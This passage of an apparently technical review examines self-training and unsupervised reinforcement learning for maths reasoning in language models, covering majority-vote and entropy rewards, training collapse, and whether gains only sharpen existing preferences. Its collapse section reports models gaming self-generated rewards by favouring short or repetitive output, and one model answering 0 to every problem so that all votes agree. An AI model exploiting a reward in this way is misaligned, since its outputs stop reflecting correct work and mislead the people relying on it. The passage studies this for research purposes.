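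$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x;\, \tau)} \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model at the start of the round and $\tau$ is the temperature at which it writes.

Sampling at a temperature $\tau$ below 1 makes likely tokens appear more often than their probabilities imply. At $\tau = 0.6$, tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 appear 66% and 34% of the time, and training moves the prediction towards those frequencies. The frequencies are proportional to $p_k^{1/\tau}$. Grandvalet and Bengio sharpened their provisional labels in the same way, with $\lambda = 1 - \tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the frequencies match the predictions, so the average update at the start of a round is zero, as it is with a soft pseudo-label that repeats the current prediction.

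The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. The scores average the chances of at least one correct answer in 1, 8 and 32 attempts, over six maths tests:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No training, best temperature | 43.7% |
| Answers written once, by the original model | 45.5% |
| New answers every round, temperature 1 | 44.6% |
| New answers every round, temperature rising from 0.6 to 1 | 55.0% |

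Of the nine models tested, only this one and Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved in this average, by 11.4 and 6.7 points. The reported version of each trained model is the one with the best average on these same tests, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

Lowering the sampling temperature can raise a model's score without any training, so a fair test of self-training compares the trained model with the untrained model at its best temperature. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 46.6% at temperature 1 and 55.8% after SePT, but the untrained model reached 54.9% at a lower temperature. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a lower temperature accounts for only about a third of the rise from 38.2% to 55.0%.

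### Early gains, later collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as rewards based on true answers. Then the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four settings for each of five rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

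The rewards fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution favours short answers, since ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was based on majority voting.

The model can end up much like a collapsed classifier. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much sucrose a solution needs and how fast a wheel can turn. Its reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both problems. All the samples agreed on 0, so both answers got the full reward.

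How soon collapse comes depends partly on the size of the training set and the number of solutions per vote. He et al. ran 600 updates on training sets of different sizes. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and the model trained on 32 problems did stay closer to the original. This would make test-time training relatively safe, and training on the 40 AMC questions did not cause collapse. More solutions per vote made collapse come sooner. With 32 per question, it came within 180 updates, while with 8 or fewer the model stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

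The starting model matters most. Almost all the rewards were wrong by update 40 with Llama-3.1-8B, and by about update 200 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Another 1.5B model, already trained on worked solutions, still had more than 80% correct rewards at the end. He et al. therefore propose the "Model Collapse Step", the update at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

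Computing the Model Collapse Step requires true answers, although they say this test needs no ground-truth labels. By their own definition, a reward is correct if it matches the one the true answer would give.

Some changes to the reward delay the decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses votes on a rephrased version of each question, much as FixMatch compares two versions of an image. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of its votes stayed stable, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before it gains more votes.

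Having the model check its own answers can also help if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Self-checking worked better than rewarding low entropy, and accuracy continued to improve. However, the base model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

### Does training only sharpen existing preferences?

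He and colleagues argue that rewards based on a model's own confidence only strengthen what it already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training on one round of votes ran to completion, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, three such rounds raise an answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93, whether or not it is correct. Real updates produce only part of this increase. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more likely. Those assumptions alone don't ensure that its probability reaches 1, because the increases could shrink too quickly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the most likely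 answer towards 1.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the starting model's influence fades exponentially over repeated rounds when the reward is the log-probability of the model's own response. This seems to contradict the dependence on the starting model described above, but the theorem explains growing confidence, not growing accuracy. They count a model as failing when it gives its own most likely response a probability of at most 1/2, so a model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer counts as a success.

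When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, it mostly became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. SePT shows a similar effect in Qwen3-8B-Base. The model's chance of being right on the first attempt rose by 5.0 points, but its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell by 2.6 points. It seems to have become more consistent without solving a wider range of problems.

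Other results don't fit pure sharpening. If training only strengthened the majority answer to each question, accuracy could not exceed that of the original model's majority vote. Yet with 1,024 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% right before training, and single answers from the trained model got 68.1%. For the version with 1.5 billion weights, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. (He and colleagues give the test as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match Zuo and colleagues' results for AMC, so the label is probably wrong.)

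The theorem treats each question separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems for which the highest-rewarded solution was mostly wrong, yet the model began to answer two other problems correctly. Li and colleagues compared predictions before and after SePT at 240 points in partly written solutions. At seven of them, the most likely token had changed, which adjusting the temperature cannot cause.

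A model can get better at other questions without learning new mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the problems in the easiest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale and 22.3% in the hardest, so difficulty was evidently not the main obstacle at first. Its solutions to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens. After training with majority votes, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. The model may have initially rambled or failed to state its answer properly, and learning to finish a solution would help on every question. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise attributes the large gains of some maths models to starting scores near zero, caused by trouble following instructions.

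The size of the gains also depends heavily on the model family. SePT clearly helped only two Qwen2.5 models, entropy minimisation did little for Llama, and majority-vote training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by an average of 8.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 23.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviours that Qwen already has. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) mentions contamination as another possible source of gains, meaning that the test problems may have been in a model's pretraining data. Sharpening could then bring back memorised answers.

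Contamination cannot explain every gain. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, researchers pretrained a model with 7 billion weights on data from which they had strictly removed such overlaps. About ten updates of entropy minimisation on a single unlabelled example still substantially improved its reasoning. One example can hardly teach much mathematics, so this also suggests that the training mainly draws out existing ability.

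### The prompt and the weights compared

The same selected answers could go into a prompt or a training set. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, write down a loss for training on them:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1 - H(x))\, L_{\text{pseudo}}(x)\big]$$

Here $H(x)$ is the normalised entropy of the sampled answers, as in COSP, so questions with more agreement get more weight. The labelled term would keep the model's answers close to the true labels, as it does in a classifier. The paper leaves this training to future work and tests only prompts. Between 91% and 100% of the selected answers were correct, yet the number of questions answered correctly changed by at most two on each of the four data sets, which had 50 or 100 questions each.

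Removing a wrong pseudo-demonstration from the prompt removes its effect because prompting doesn't change the weights, but training can store the error in them. Li and colleagues replaced the final answers in some of a model's responses with wrong ones and trained on the result. The wrong answers became more likely on those questions, even without the responses in the prompt. The rest of the reasoning also became more likely on new questions, so good and bad parts of the same response can both persist.

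These methods differ in how many times the model's answers feed back into it. COSP uses the model's first answers to influence its second ones and then stops. IterPSD runs for two or three rounds on translation. SePT had renewed its training answers 300 times when Li and colleagues tested it. They also trained a copy on fresh answers from the original model, with otherwise matched settings, and it got only 40.7% right on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for SePT, so feedback accounts for much of the gain. Feedback also lets a popular mistake win more votes in each round, although prompts can accumulate errors over repeated rounds too.

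COSP uses the entropy of a model's answers to choose questions for the prompt. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes EMPO, which trains the model to lower a similar entropy. Each answer's reward is the share of samples with the same meaning, so if seven samples split 5, 1 and 1 among three answers, those answers get rewards of 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on maths from 33.7% to 51.6%. But if all of a model's answers to each question have the same meaning, entropy is zero on every question and can no longer help separate good answers from bad ones. This is an inference, but it is consistent with experiments in which agreement kept rising while accuracy fell.

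COSP, a prompting method, samples 14 solutions per question. Zuo and colleagues, who update the weights, sample 64 per question in each pass through the data. That comes to 640 over 10 passes on MATH-500 and 5,120 over 80 passes on AIME, and the updates take further computation. Direct entropy minimisation needs about a thirteenth of the computation that Agarwal and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. A trained model doesn't have to read demonstrations before every question, so with enough later questions, training could take less computation overall than prompting. These figures come from different set-ups and don't show how many questions that would take. Prompting, unlike training, works without access to the weights.

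Neither approach needs exactly calibrated probabilities. COSP needs only a few correct answers among the most confident ones. Majority-vote training uses all the questions, which suggests that confidence should have to track correctness across more of them, but the evidence is mixed. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other tests. With large training sets, however, the same reward led to collapse.

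Agarwal and colleagues provide a partial comparison, because they also reduced the same model's entropy without training. One method, which changes the token scores while the model writes until their entropy reaches a set minimum, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 19.6% to 21.7% on the maths tests. Adjusting the temperature at each token raised it to 23.1%. Both methods did better than training the weights to lower entropy, which reached 20.5% at best.

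Li and colleagues come closer to comparing prompts with training. They gave an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginning of a solution to finish, on 107 problems from MATH-500. It got 57.8% right with no beginning supplied, 55.4% with beginnings it had written itself, and 68.5% with equally long beginnings from the SePT-trained version. Text in the prompt could therefore pass on some of what training had added, while the untrained model's own text gave no benefit. The test doesn't show whether pseudo-demonstrations could do the same, because it used beginnings of solutions to the same problems rather than worked examples of other problems.
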